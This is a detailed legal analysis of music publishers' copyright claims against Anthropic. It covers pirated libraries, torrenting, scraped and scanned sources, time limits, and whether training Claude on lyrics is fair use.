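Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music rely on non-confidential versions of the LibGen and PiLiMi catalogues. They say the catalogues list at least hundreds of books containing their lyrics and sheet music, as well as individual pieces of sheet music. Their examples include *The Beatles Complete Scores*, which contains "Twist and Shout", and *Best of Taylor Swift Songbook*, which contains "Cruel Summer". Licensed companies produced many of the books, which typically carry a warning against unauthorised copying.

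This is a sensible way to identify songbooks, but a catalogue entry does not prove that Anthropic held a usable copy of a particular song. The file might be empty, damaged or mislabelled, or contain a different edition. Judge Alsup noted evidence that Anthropic had removed empty files and duplicates before arriving at the totals he gave.

Anthropic's own files could settle the matter. In September 2025 a magistrate judge in Concord I ordered the company to give the music publishers in that case the text and metadata of its LibGen and PiLiMi datasets, as PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) reports. Sony and Warner would have to obtain the material in their own case, but they could then search it for their lyrics. That would be much more reliable than searching a list of titles and might add songs to Exhibit A.

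### Why the pirated library was not fair use

Anthropic argued in Bartz that it had copied the books for one use, training language models. The authors said there were two uses: building a permanent library, and training particular models on parts of it. This mattered because the Supreme Court's *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) requires courts to judge each use of a work separately and to look at what the user did with the work, regardless of intent.

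Judge Alsup agreed with the authors because of how Anthropic treated the files. Anthropic did not train models on every book it had pirated. It kept books even after deciding never to train on them, and it planned to "store everything forever". Hundreds of engineers could copy books from the library for other purposes, and some did. Training was therefore only one of the library's purposes, and Anthropic needed a separate justification for having the library.

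All four fair use factors went against the company:

- **Purpose.** The pirated library was a substitute for one that Anthropic could have paid for, so the use was not transformative.
- **Nature of the works.** The books were expressive, and Anthropic valued them for that reason.
- **Amount.** Anthropic took millions of complete books on the chance that some would prove useful.
- **Market.** The pirated copies displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy".

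Anthropic replied that the loss of one sale was too small to matter. Judge Alsup answered that a court must consider what would happen if it approved such conduct generally. He pointed out that Anthropic's own lawyer had said at the hearing that letting researchers take any textbook they wanted "would destroy the academic publishing market". Anthropic also argued that it could have borrowed books from a library or bought them second-hand, without paying the authors anything. The judge replied that it had pirated them instead. Buying a copy later would not remove its liability, though it might affect the damages.

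He also doubted that any AI company could justify pirating a book it could have bought, and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if the company trained on the copy immediately and then discarded it. But he expressly did not decide the case on that basis. He relied on evidence that Anthropic had kept a general library, so another judge could reject his broader statement and still reach the same result about the same files.

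The reasoning in Bartz applies fairly easily to songbooks. Shops sell them, lyrics are highly expressive, and Anthropic allegedly put them in the same library as the novels. The lost sales are less direct, because the buyer of a songbook pays the company that produced it, and the song's publisher presumably receives only a share. Judge Lee also does not have to follow Bartz, because one district judge's ruling does not bind another.

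### How other judges have treated torrenting

Two days later, Judge Chhabria, a colleague of Judge Alsup, took a different view of pirated downloads. He ruled on whether Meta's use of authors' books was fair use in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The authors suing Meta argued that downloading copies from pirate libraries was an infringement separate from the training, but they lost that argument, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (2025). Under Judge Chhabria's approach, a court considers a download in light of the company's purpose. If the training is fair use, the download that made it possible is likely to be fair use too.

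Anthropic will probably prefer this approach, but it might still lose under it. Anthropic kept books that it had decided not to train on, and a court would still have to ask what those copies were for. *Judge: Pirate libraries may have profited from Meta torrenting* reports that Judge Chhabria thought torrenting could count against an AI company if the downloads had benefited the people who ran the pirate libraries and so helped them to continue. Sony and Warner allege that Anthropic did help to keep BitTorrent and the pirate libraries going, since they survive only as long as they have users. They would need evidence for this, and records of Anthropic's uploads would be the obvious place to look.

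The distribution claim in *Kadrey* is undecided. Meta argues that fair use also covers any uploading. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) reports that Judge Chhabria will not hear the summary judgment motions on the claim until 25 February 2027. His ruling could be an early guide to whether an AI developer can defend uploading as part of gathering training data.

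Judge Lee's June 2026 ruling against Meta may matter more to Sony and Warner, since she is expected to hear their case. Meta argued that the film owners had to identify the AI models it had trained on their films, but she disagreed. The decisions Meta relied on concerned claims that a company had made unlawful copies during training, so those plaintiffs had to allege that it had trained on their works. The film owners claimed that the torrenting itself infringed their rights, so whether they had stated a claim didn't depend on what Meta did with the films afterwards.

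At that stage, Meta did not dispute that downloading and uploading are infringing acts, and Judge Lee did not consider fair use. Her decision therefore suggests that Count I would survive a similar motion from Anthropic, but leaves open whether she would agree with Judge Alsup or Judge Chhabria on that defence.

### Whether the pirated books reached Claude

Anthropic publicly denies that it trained its commercial Claude models on the books it torrented. In Bartz, it said it had used the LibGen and PiLiMi datasets in only one model, a research model. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music argue that the denial depends on a narrow definition of "training" and allege that the books influenced Claude in two indirect ways.

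The publishers allege that a non-commercial model trained on the pirated books produced synthetic data, which is text generated by one model and used to train another. They also allege that a model trained on the pirated books gave feedback on answers from at least one commercial Claude model during its development. They cite no document for either allegation, so the evidence will have to come from Anthropic.

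Even if both allegations are true, they would not show that Claude learned the publishers' lyrics from pirated songbooks. A research model could read a songbook and write thousands of pages of synthetic text without including a line from any of its songs. Feedback is even weaker evidence, because a model that grades answers can pass on preferences without passing on any text. The publishers would have a much better case for copying if they found their lyrics in the synthetic data.

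The publishers also point to a filing in Concord I in which Anthropic resisted making the contents of the datasets public, saying this would reveal what it had "possessed and used as part of its LLM development". The publishers treat this as inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier statement, but both statements could be true, because developing a research model is also LLM development.

Judge Alsup's findings give the publishers somewhat more support. He wrote that Anthropic used different parts of Books3 (a smaller collection of pirated books), LibGen and PiLiMi to train "different LLMs", which sounds like more than one model. He did not say which of them, if any, Anthropic had sold. Anthropic produced a spreadsheet showing the contents of various models' training data but then took it back, and the judge held the resulting gaps in the evidence against the company.

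Count I does not depend on what Anthropic did with the books, because the publishers claim that the torrenting was unlawful "[r]egardless of subsequent use". Judge Lee accepted the same reasoning in the Meta case. How the books were used could still affect the fair use defence. Under Judge Chhabria's approach, Anthropic would want to show that it downloaded the books for training, but it denies training its commercial models on them. The publishers want to connect the books to Claude, but a closer connection would make it easier for Anthropic to argue that training was always the purpose.

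The publishers also cite unsealed Bartz filings to allege that Anthropic used LibGen books in connection with its guardrails. This use may help them more, because checking whether an answer matches a book is a different task from training a model on it. If the allegation is right, it supports Judge Alsup's view that the library served several purposes, although Anthropic could reply that preventing infringement is a good reason to keep a copy.

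### The three-year time limit

Under section 507(b) of the Copyright Act, an owner must sue within three years after the claim "accrued". The publishers sued on 28 August 2026. If the claims over the downloads accrued when the downloads took place, the publishers sued too late, because the three years ended in June 2024 for the LibGen download and in July 2025 for the PiLiMi download.

Courts in California, however, follow the Ninth Circuit's discovery rule, under which a claim accrues when the owner learns, or reasonably should have learned, of the infringement. Sony and Warner therefore sued in time unless they knew, or should have known, about the torrenting before 28 August 2023.

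If they pass that test, they can seek damages for both downloads under *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), a Supreme Court case that Warner Chappell lost. Sherman Nealy, a Florida music producer, sued in 2018 over uses of his songs that went back ten years. Warner Chappell argued that even if the discovery rule allowed his claims, he could recover money only for the three years before he sued. The Court ruled 6–3 that the Act sets a deadline for suing but doesn't separately limit how far back damages can go.

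The majority in *Nealy* assumed, without deciding, that the discovery rule was valid. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the three dissenters, thought the Act almost certainly did not allow the rule in ordinary cases. If the Supreme Court adopted his view before this case ended, Counts I and II would probably have been filed too late unless the publishers could show that Anthropic had wrongfully concealed the downloads.

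Under the present rule, the publishers have the stronger argument. Anthropic could point to two public warnings before the cut-off date, both cited in the publishers' complaint. In December 2021 its researchers published a paper disclosing that they had used the Pile, a public dataset that includes Books3. On 19 August 2023, nine days before the cut-off, *The Atlantic* reported on the pirated books in Books3. A music publisher who read both might well have suspected that Anthropic used pirated books. But Mann had obtained Books3 separately, and neither publication revealed that Anthropic had torrented millions of other books from LibGen and PiLiMi.

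When the other music publishers found out about the torrenting also helps Sony and Warner. Universal, Concord and ABKCO were already suing Anthropic, and could demand documents from it, when they learned of the torrenting from the July 2025 Bartz ruling. Their Concord II complaint alleges that Anthropic had concealed it from them until then. If companies that were already suing Anthropic did not know, it is hard to see why Sony and Warner should have found out two years earlier. Anthropic may dispute that it concealed the torrenting, but the discovery rule does not require the publishers to prove that it did.

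The publishers do not say in their complaint when they learned of the downloads, and the dates they give for the torrenting are more than three years before they sued. Anthropic could ask the judge to dismiss the claim as too late, though she would probably let the publishers amend it to explain when and how they found out.

The *Bartz* class action offers them only limited help as an alternative. Judge Chhabria noted in *Kadrey* that the limitations period normally pauses for potential class members while a proposed class action is pending. But the book authors did not sue until August 2024, two months after the three-year period for the LibGen download had ended. The pause could therefore save only the PiLiMi claim, and only if the songbooks' copyright owners belonged to the proposed class for long enough.

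The time limit is much less of a threat to the claims about recent versions of Claude. Each new infringement starts its own three-year period, as the Supreme Court explained in *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer* (2014), so the publishers can sue over lyrics that Anthropic copied in 2025 or 2026 even if they are too late to sue over the torrenting.

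## Scraped websites, public datasets and scanned books

Anthropic allegedly got the lyrics to the songs in Exhibit B from licensed lyric websites, datasets compiled by others, and second-hand songbooks that it bought and cut up. It has acknowledged using several of these sources, but the publishers mostly have to infer that the material it took included their lyrics.

### Anthropic's web crawler

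Anthropic's web crawler, ClaudeBot, is a program that requests a page, saves its contents and follows its links to further pages. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music quote the system cards (documents Anthropic publishes about new models) for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, both released in June 2026. In these cards, Anthropic acknowledges using a "general-purpose web crawler" to collect training data from public websites. Anthropic doesn't name any of the sites in the quoted passages.

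The publishers allege that Anthropic scraped their lyrics from MusixMatch and LyricFind, two services licensed to display them, but they cite no record of Anthropic accessing either service. Their main evidence is that Claude can write out their lyrics word for word, which they say it could not do unless Anthropic had trained it on them. This is good evidence that the lyrics were in the training data, since a model is very unlikely to produce a whole verse by chance. It is much weaker evidence of where Anthropic got them, because the same words also appear in public datasets, video captions and songbooks.

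The publishers list scraping as a separate infringement, so they have to prove that it happened. The two lyric services may have evidence, because web servers normally log each request along with the crawler's self-reported name. The publishers could subpoena any logs that survive. These would show which pages ClaudeBot fetched, but not what Anthropic later kept for training.

### Website terms and display licences

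The publishers say scraping MusixMatch and LyricFind was a "direct violation" of the sites' terms. Hong reports that MusixMatch's user agreement forbids scraping and distributing its content, and that LyricFind prohibits reproduction "unless otherwise stated".

Breaking a website's terms is legally separate from infringing copyright. The terms are at most a contract between the site and its visitor, so the site would normally be the one to sue. The publishers do not run either site and bring no contract claim. Their copyright claim does not depend on the terms, because copyright binds everyone, whether or not they agreed to anything.

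A lyric website may not have a useful contract claim. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the lyric site Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The federal appeals court in New York held that the Copyright Act displaced the claim, because the complaint was essentially about copying and Genius did not own the songs. That decision does not bind a California court, but it may explain why music publishers, rather than lyric websites, are bringing this case.

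Unlike Round Hill's suit, Sony and Warner's includes no claim for circumventing access controls. The owners of the lyrics might have such a claim if a site had put up technical barriers and Anthropic had broken through them.

Anthropic could argue that a site which lets anyone read a lyric has given permission to copy it. This is partly true, because a reader's browser has to make a temporary copy to show the page. But a licensee can pass on only the rights it received. If the licences cover only display, as the publishers say, neither site could have given Anthropic permission to copy lyrics for training, even if it allowed Anthropic's crawler. The publishers describe the licences only in general terms, though, so Anthropic will want to read them, particularly any clause that lets a site supply lyrics to other businesses.

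### Whether lyrics are freely available

The publishers quote only the word "freely" from Anthropic's claim about the availability of lyrics online and do not say where Anthropic used it, so its meaning is uncertain. Anthropic was right if it meant that people can read most lyrics without paying, but not if it meant that anyone may copy them without permission, because putting a work online does not end its copyright.

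*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), one of Anthropic's sources, classifies its training data by three separate tests: whether the public could readily get it, whether it was obtained and used within the host's terms, and whether its authors had consented. It lists its Common Crawl web pages as public and within the terms, but without the authors' consent. It lists its YouTube captions as public but meeting neither of the other tests.

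Free access could still help Anthropic's fair use defence. Judge Alsup objected to the pirated library in Bartz partly because Anthropic took books it could have bought, whereas access to a free web page isn't for sale. But businesses can buy licensed lyrics in bulk from aggregators, so there was a paid alternative. Crawling also doesn't benefit the advertisers who fund the free pages.

### Common Crawl

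Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that AI developers have used for years. Gao and colleagues describe it as a collection of crawls from 2008 onwards, containing raw pages and extracted text, while the publishers date its earliest version to 2013. The publishers allege that it contains "innumerable" copies of their lyrics from MusixMatch, LyricFind and other licensed sites.

Anthropic disclosed its use of the Common Crawl archive early. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) describes the data behind a series of Anthropic's research models, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Filtered Common Crawl pages made up 55% of the ordinary-language text, or about 220 billion tokens. Mann led the data collection.

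The paper is solid evidence that Anthropic copied a large part of Common Crawl, but it came out 15 months before the first public version of Claude and describes other models. Anthropic also filtered the pages heavily and removed near-duplicates, so a lyric in the archive may not have reached the training set. Filters often discard short, repetitive text such as lyric pages. The publishers could still sue over the original download, which copied the lyric even if Anthropic later discarded it. To show that Anthropic trained Claude on the lyric, they would need the filtered data.

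### The Pile and its YouTube captions

EleutherAI, an AI research group, released The Pile, a free collection of 22 datasets totalling 825 gibibytes of text. It includes web pages, scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and film subtitles. The parts that matter most to the music publishers are Books3 and YouTube Subtitles.

YouTube Subtitles contains the captions of 173,651 videos. Gao and colleagues used only captions written by people, not those YouTube generated automatically, so the dataset could contain accurate lyrics if record companies had typed them into their official videos. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege that the dataset includes captions from official music videos and lyric videos of their songs, but they name no videos. The dataset makes up only 0.6% of The Pile by weight, and much of it is educational material and ordinary speech, so it probably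 contributed far fewer lyrics than Common Crawl did.

Askell and colleagues took most of their smaller datasets from The Pile. Their incomplete list included Wikipedia, legal documents and film scripts, but not Books3 or YouTube Subtitles. In July 2024, Proof News reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had confirmed using The Pile for Claude. The spokesperson said that YouTube's terms covered direct use of YouTube, which was different from using The Pile. That is a reasonable point about the terms, because EleutherAI had collected the captions, but it is not a defense to a copyright claim. Anthropic made a new copy when it downloaded the dataset, and the publishers can sue over that copy no matter who made the first one.

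The publishers also say Anthropic has admitted training its models on "YouTube transcripts from the Pile". They contrast this with an internal memo in which an Anthropic employee questioned the legal status of transcribing audio from scraped YouTube videos. But transcribing audio is different from downloading existing captions, so the memo is weaker evidence that Anthropic doubted its right to use The Pile. The publishers cite the same Bartz exhibit to support their claim that Anthropic still trains its newest models on The Pile. Bartz settled in September 2025, so a document from that case is unlikely to show what data was used to train a model released in 2026.

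### Books3

Books3 came from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released it in 2020, and EleutherAI then included it in The Pile. Judge Alsup found in Bartz that Mann separately downloaded 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021. Sony and Warner do not allege that Mann used BitTorrent to get Books3, so they place it under Count III, which is against Anthropic alone.

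The evidence is stronger for Books3 than for the other datasets. The publishers say Anthropic has admitted using Books3 for training while knowing that it contained at least 183,000 pirated books. An internal memo praised the dataset's quality and questioned its legal status. The publishers also name books in the dataset, including *VH1's 100 Greatest Songs of Rock & Roll*, which contains "Maggie May", and *Alternative Rock Sheet Music Collection*, which contains "We Are Young".

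Anthropic could also have learned of the problem from the dataset's public description, a paper that Askell and colleagues cited. In it, Gao and colleagues wrote that the owners of the books had not authorised the host to post them. EleutherAI published code that let users rebuild The Pile without particular parts, so anyone could use the rest without taking Books3. Gao and colleagues defended their own copying as fair use, arguing partly that it was non-commercial, but Anthropic could not easily make that argument for Claude.

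The 2021 figures also show that Books3 was not Anthropic's only source of books. Askell and colleagues reported 128 billion tokens of "internet books", or 32% of their ordinary-language text, and did not repeat any data in training. Books3 comes to about 32 billion tokens at the average conversion rate Gao and colleagues give for The Pile, so it could have supplied only about a quarter of those book tokens. Askell and colleagues do not say where the rest came from.

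Anthropic's time-limit defence is stronger for Books3 than for the pirate libraries, because the two public warnings before the cut-off date, Anthropic's 2021 paper and *The Atlantic*'s article, were about The Pile and Books3. Even if the publishers sued too late over Mann's original download, they could still claim for any copies Anthropic made in the three years before the lawsuit.

The table separates what Anthropic has acknowledged from what the publishers still have to prove. Some of the acknowledgements come from the publishers' account of documents in other cases.

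| Source | Acknowledged by Anthropic | Inferred or alleged by the publishers |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Collects training data from public websites | Copied lyrics from MusixMatch and LyricFind |
| Common Crawl | Supplied 55% of the ordinary-language text for research models in 2021 | Put the publishers' lyrics into Claude's training data, including for recent models |
| The Pile | Supplied data for the 2021 research models and for Claude | Still supplies data for the newest models |
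| YouTube Subtitles | Used to train Anthropic's models, according to the publishers | Contains captions with the publishers' lyrics |
| Books3 | Used in training, with knowledge that it contained pirated books, according to the publishers | Put particular songbooks into Claude's training data |

### Project Panama

Anthropic also bought printed books, in an effort its executives called Project Panama. Price (2026), in *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan*, quotes a Washington Post report that the executives stepped up the work in early 2024 and wanted to keep it quiet. Within about a year, Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars buying and cutting up millions of books, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan*. The Numismatic Bibliomania Society, quoting the same report, names the used-book retailers Better World Books and World of Books among the suppliers and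 adds that Anthropic often bought tens of thousands of books at a time.

The method is called destructive scanning. Futurism's *Low Quality Internet Speak* describes how a hydraulic machine cut the books, high-speed scanners copied the loose pages and a recycling company took the paper away. Anthropic added the digital text to its central library for possible use in training.

Sony and Warner allege that hundreds of songbooks and sheet music collections went through this process, but they don't name any or cite a list. Since Anthropic wanted to scan "all the books in the world" and bought from general second-hand dealers, the millions of books very likely included some songbooks. But the publishers will need purchase or scanning records to show which of their songs Anthropic copied.

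The publishers also quote an unsealed 2024 planning document in which Anthropic staff wrote, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The line is embarrassing but is weak evidence that Anthropic thought it was breaking the law. According to the publishers, employees recognised that destroying books could symbolise what many people think AI is doing to the arts, which is a concern about reputation. By then Anthropic had also become less willing to train on pirated books for legal reasons, and buying copies was the more cautious choice.

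Scanning has since raised a question outside copyright. Axios' *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books* (2026) reports that more than a dozen civil society groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to examine the practice, partly because large AI companies may be destroying material their rivals need. An investigation could lead to restrictions on future scanning, but it would not determine whether Anthropic infringed the music publishers' rights.

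### Whether the Bartz ruling on scanning covers songbooks

In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that digitising the purchased books was fair use. Loeb & Loeb (2025) report that he found Anthropic had bought its copies "fair and square" and called the digitisation a "mere format change" that saved space and made the books searchable. Ropes & Gray (2025) add that each digital file replaced a destroyed original, so the scanning did not increase the number of copies, and that Anthropic did not distribute the files outside the company.

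This ruling is firmer than the judge's findings about the pirated books because Anthropic won on scanning even though the judge read the evidence in the authors' favour (Sookman, 2025). But no appeals court reviewed the ruling before the settlement, and Judge Lee is free to disagree with it.

Scanned songbooks probably have much the same legal status as scanned novels, even though the company that produces a songbook often does not own the songs. Anthropic could buy a songbook from a dealer without ever dealing with Sony or Warner. The Copyright Act lets the owner of a lawfully made copy resell or destroy it, whoever owns the works inside, and a licensed songbook is a lawfully made copy. Owning it does not by itself give anyone the right to scan it, but the same was true of the novels in Bartz. Judge Alsup allowed those scans because of the number of copies and where they went, and his reasons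 apply to every work in a book.

The publishers can point out that they license both printed and digital songbooks, so a scan replaces something they sell. Judge Alsup considered a similar argument. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* quotes him accepting that the authors could have charged Anthropic more for digital copies if the law had barred the format change, but he did not think copyright entitled them to that extra money. Judge Lee might give the argument more weight if the publishers showed that digital songbooks are an established business.

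They also object that Google Books, on which Anthropic modelled its project, gives readers a free search tool, while Anthropic keeps its library to itself. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, keeping the library private helps Anthropic, though the objection may be a fair criticism of the project's public value. He considered replacing a printed book with a private scan more clearly transformative than Google's scanning, which had added at least one copy. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York ruled against a library that lent its scans to the public, although the library claimed to lend no more scans than it held printed copies.

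The publishers have a better argument if Claude gave users lyrics from scanned books. Judge Alsup relied on the lack of evidence that Anthropic had shown, shared or sold the digital copies to outsiders, and the Bartz plaintiffs did not claim that Claude's answers infringed their books. Sony and Warner do claim that Claude's answers infringe their lyrics, but they would have to connect an answer to a scanned songbook, which will be difficult when the same words are widely available online.

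The ruling on scanning also covers only the digital file that replaced the printed book. Sony and Warner allege that Anthropic made further copies whenever it assembled a new mixture of training data, including for internal experiments. Those copies did not replace printed books, so Anthropic has to defend them by arguing separately that training itself is fair use.

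## Whether training on lyrics is fair use

Anthropic's main defence to the training claims is fair use, which it has to prove. It has argued this at length in Concord I, in which Universal, Concord and ABKCO accuse it of training earlier versions of Claude on 499 songs. Judge Lee heard arguments on both sides' motions for summary judgment in October 2026. She will probably hear the Sony and Warner suit too and face much the same arguments.

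### Anthropic's argument and the objections to it

Anthropic says that it swept up the lyrics with other text from the web and trained Claude on them along with billions of other copyrighted works, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Its stated aim, which PYMNTS quotes, was to "help Claude understand human language". Konnath reports that Anthropic compared Claude's learning to the way people read and absorb the themes of what they have read. The argument rests on three premises:

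1. Training extracts patterns of language from lyrics, and nobody owns those patterns.
2. People enjoy lyrics as part of a song, whereas Anthropic uses them to build a tool for many kinds of work.
3. Anthropic does not show its training copies to the public, so those copies do not replace the songs.

Universal, Concord and ABKCO dispute all three in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026).

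On patterns, the publishers argue that Anthropic's own records show it trained Claude on lyrics so that the model could answer requests for them. A model that can recite a verse has retained more than patterns of language. Even the patterns may be protected by copyright. In *Kadrey*, Meta argued that it had used only the functional elements of the authors' books, and Judge Chhabria rejected this because writers express their ideas through their choice and order of words. But he still ruled that Meta's training was fair use on the evidence before him, so Anthropic could lose this point and still win on fair use.

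The three companies say that, when weighing the purpose of the use, the court must ask what Anthropic did with lyrics in particular. They see no evidence that lyrics taught Claude to write computer code, solve equations or interpret radiology images. In their view, Anthropic used lyrics to make a product that supplies lyrics, which is what the companies do themselves. This is a fair challenge to Anthropic, which carries the burden of proof, but such evidence may not exist for any text. A model learns English from its whole training corpus, and engineers can rarely trace an ability to one kind of document.

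On whether the public can get lyrics through Claude, the companies say they got it to write exact or nearly exact lyrics for all 499 songs during their investigation. According to PayAuthors, Anthropic replies that the person who prompts Claude is the one who infringes, that the companies' own agents prompted many of these answers, and that it has long had guardrails and later strengthened them. Legal responsibility for the answers is a separate issue from whether training is fair use, which turns here on whether a judge should treat the answers as evidence of why Anthropic copied the lyrics.

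### What Judge Alsup decided about training

Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Bartz ruling of June 2025 was the first substantive decision on how fair use applies to generative AI. The authors who sued objected to Anthropic making a working copy of each book it chose for training, cleaning the text, converting it into tokens and copying the tokens repeatedly during training. They also said that the finished models kept compressed copies of their books. Judge Alsup assumed for the purposes of the motion that this was true and still found the training fair, so memorisation inside a model was not enough to defeat Anthropic's defence.

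The authors argued that training a model on their books was like training a person to read and write, so they should be able to charge for it. Judge Alsup accepted the comparison but wrote that, although people may have to pay to get hold of a book, it would be "unthinkable" to charge them each time they reread it, remembered it or drew on it in their own writing. The authors also objected that Anthropic wanted their creative expression and not just facts or grammar. He replied that a person may read the modern classics for their exceptional prose, memorise them and write in a blend of their styles. He also rejected the argument that the law should forbid computers to do what it lets people do. He wrote that Anthropic's models learned from books as an aspiring writer does, to "turn a hard corner and create something different".

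The judge found that the creative nature of the books counted against Anthropic. He did not count the amount of copying against the company, because training needs a vast quantity of text and none of the copying had made the books available to the public. He also found no market harm of the kind that copyright law prevents. Weighing the factors, he ruled that the training was fair use.

Judge Alsup made this ruling on the basis that Claude had never given a user an infringing copy of the authors' books, and the authors did not allege that it had. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text, which he likened to the limits Google set on how much of a book its search results could show. He wrote that the case would have been different if users had received infringing text, and that the authors remained free to bring such a case. Universal, Concord and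 ABKCO say that Claude did give users infringing copies of their lyrics.

The comparison with a human reader supports Anthropic's right to let Claude learn from lyrics, but not a service that recites them. A person who knows a song by heart still needs a licence to write out its words for paying customers, however innocently they learned it. The comparison is also imperfect for training, because copyright law does not restrict reading or remembering, so a reader needs no defence, while Anthropic needs one because it makes copies in order to train. Judge Chhabria found the comparison unpersuasive on the separate ground of market harm, because a person taught to write cannot produce competing works on the scale that a model can.

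### How much weight the ruling carries

*Bartz* does not bind Judge Lee and can influence her only if its reasoning persuades her. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision is not binding precedent, even on the same judge in a later case.

She has some reason to find the ruling persuasive, because it concerned the same company and closely related models, and Judge Chhabria agreed two days later that training a language model is highly transformative. The law firm Fenwick found that the two judges differed mainly over market harm. Before either judge ruled, Judge Lee called the issue "an open question" when she refused to stop Anthropic training on lyrics in March 2025, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Prohibit Anthropic From Using Lyrics To Train AI*.

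The agreement between the two judges is of limited use to Anthropic, because neither had evidence of a model reproducing the plaintiffs' works. In *Kadrey*, tests designed to make Meta's model reproduce the plaintiffs' books never produced more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of them. In the case before Judge Lee, the publishers claim that Claude reproduced hundreds of songs in full or nearly so. She could accept everything Judge Alsup wrote about learning and still conclude that his ruling doesn't settle her case.

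### The purpose of the copying

The leading case on the first factor is *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which concerned a magazine licence for Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who also licensed her pictures to magazines. The Supreme Court held that the portrait's new style and meaning did not make licensing it to a magazine fair use. When two uses have the same or a very similar purpose and the later one is commercial, the first factor will probably count against fair use unless the copier has some other justification.

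Universal, Concord and ABKCO argue that Anthropic fails this test. They say that Claude answers requests for lyrics, as their licensed websites do, and writes new lyrics that serve the same purpose as the old. For example, an advertiser could ask Claude for a jingle instead of paying a songwriter. The purposes overlap if Judge Lee describes the use as supplying lyrics, but they hardly overlap if she describes it as building a general language model. *Warhol* requires her to look at the specific use in dispute but does not specify how broadly to describe it.

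The Court's insistence on judging each use separately can also help Anthropic. Copying a lyric to train a model and writing it out for a user are separate acts, so a court could find the first fair even if the second infringes. The US Department of Justice takes roughly this position in a statement it filed on 1 September 2026 in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI, to which the government is not a party. According to *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026), the department argued that training is highly transformative and that courts should distinguish it from any infringing answers the model later gives. Under this approach, a songwriter would still have a remedy, but only for infringing answers. The statement is a legal argument and does not bind either court.

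The three companies reply that the acts belong together because, they allege, Anthropic trained Claude in order to produce the answers. They cite Claude's behaviour and Anthropic's internal records. Claude's behaviour is the stronger evidence because *Warhol* makes the test objective. The companies themselves quote that rule to dismiss Anthropic's stated aim of teaching a model how language works, so they cannot easily rely on what its employees wrote about their intentions. The records could still be evidence of what Anthropic built, for instance if they showed that engineers had rewarded a model for reciting lyrics accurately.

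Older rulings from the Ninth Circuit, which do bind Judge Lee, also help Anthropic somewhat. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the video game maker Accolade had copied Sega's programs in full to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console. It did not put Sega's creative code into the games it sold, and the court found the copying to be fair use. That supports the idea that a company may copy a whole work to reach the unprotected material inside it. But the court stressed that Accolade had no other way to reach that material, and Anthropic has many sources of English besides lyrics.

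The first factor also covers whether a use is commercial. Universal, Concord and ABKCO, who described Anthropic in March 2026 as a $380 billion company, complain that Judge Alsup did not weigh Anthropic's commercial motives when he considered training and that Judge Chhabria gave no real weight to Meta's. They have a point, since *Warhol* requires courts to balance a use's commercial nature against how transformative it is. Doing so probably would not have changed either result. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court said that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature matters, and both judges thought training was about as transformative as a use can be. Commercial use would matter more if Judge Lee found training on lyrics only moderately transformative.

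The companies also argue more broadly that fair use exists to encourage human creativity, and that machine-written lyrics, which nobody can copyright, do nothing to encourage it. This argument is less convincing. The Ninth Circuit held in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* that Google could fairly copy photographs to make thumbnails for its search engine, even though a computer made the copies and the thumbnails were not new works of art. People can also use Claude in their own creative work.

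### Creative nature and amount

The second factor favours the music publishers in every lyrics case. In *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), the Ninth Circuit placed song lyrics "within the core of copyright protection" and rejected the fair use defence of a karaoke company that displayed them without permission. The ruling binds Judge Lee, although it concerned showing lyrics to customers, not copying them for internal use.

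Winning this factor will not help the publishers much by itself. The writers who sued in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* won it too, but still lost on whether training was fair use. In *Campbell*, which concerned the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court accepted that the original was highly creative but found this of little help in deciding whether the parody was fair use.

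On the third factor, Anthropic admits copying the lyrics for training, and Concord Music Group emphasises that Anthropic used all or nearly all of each one. The judges in the book cases accepted the copying of entire works. Judge Chhabria reasoned that a whole book trains a model better than half of it would. The same reasoning readily applies to lyrics, because a model that saw only the first verse would learn less about how songs repeat and develop.

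But Judge Alsup also asked how much of the books the public could see as a result of the copying. He borrowed this approach from the New York appeals court's ruling on Google Books, where Google had copied entire books but showed readers only short extracts. The public could see none of the books' text in Bartz, but if the companies' evidence in Concord I is right, it may be able to see whole lyrics. The third factor could therefore favour Anthropic if a model reliably withholds lyrics and count against it if the model doesn't.

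### Whether lyrics differ from books

A lyric is much shorter than a book, consists almost entirely of expression, and appears on many websites. These differences are relevant to different parts of the fair use defence.

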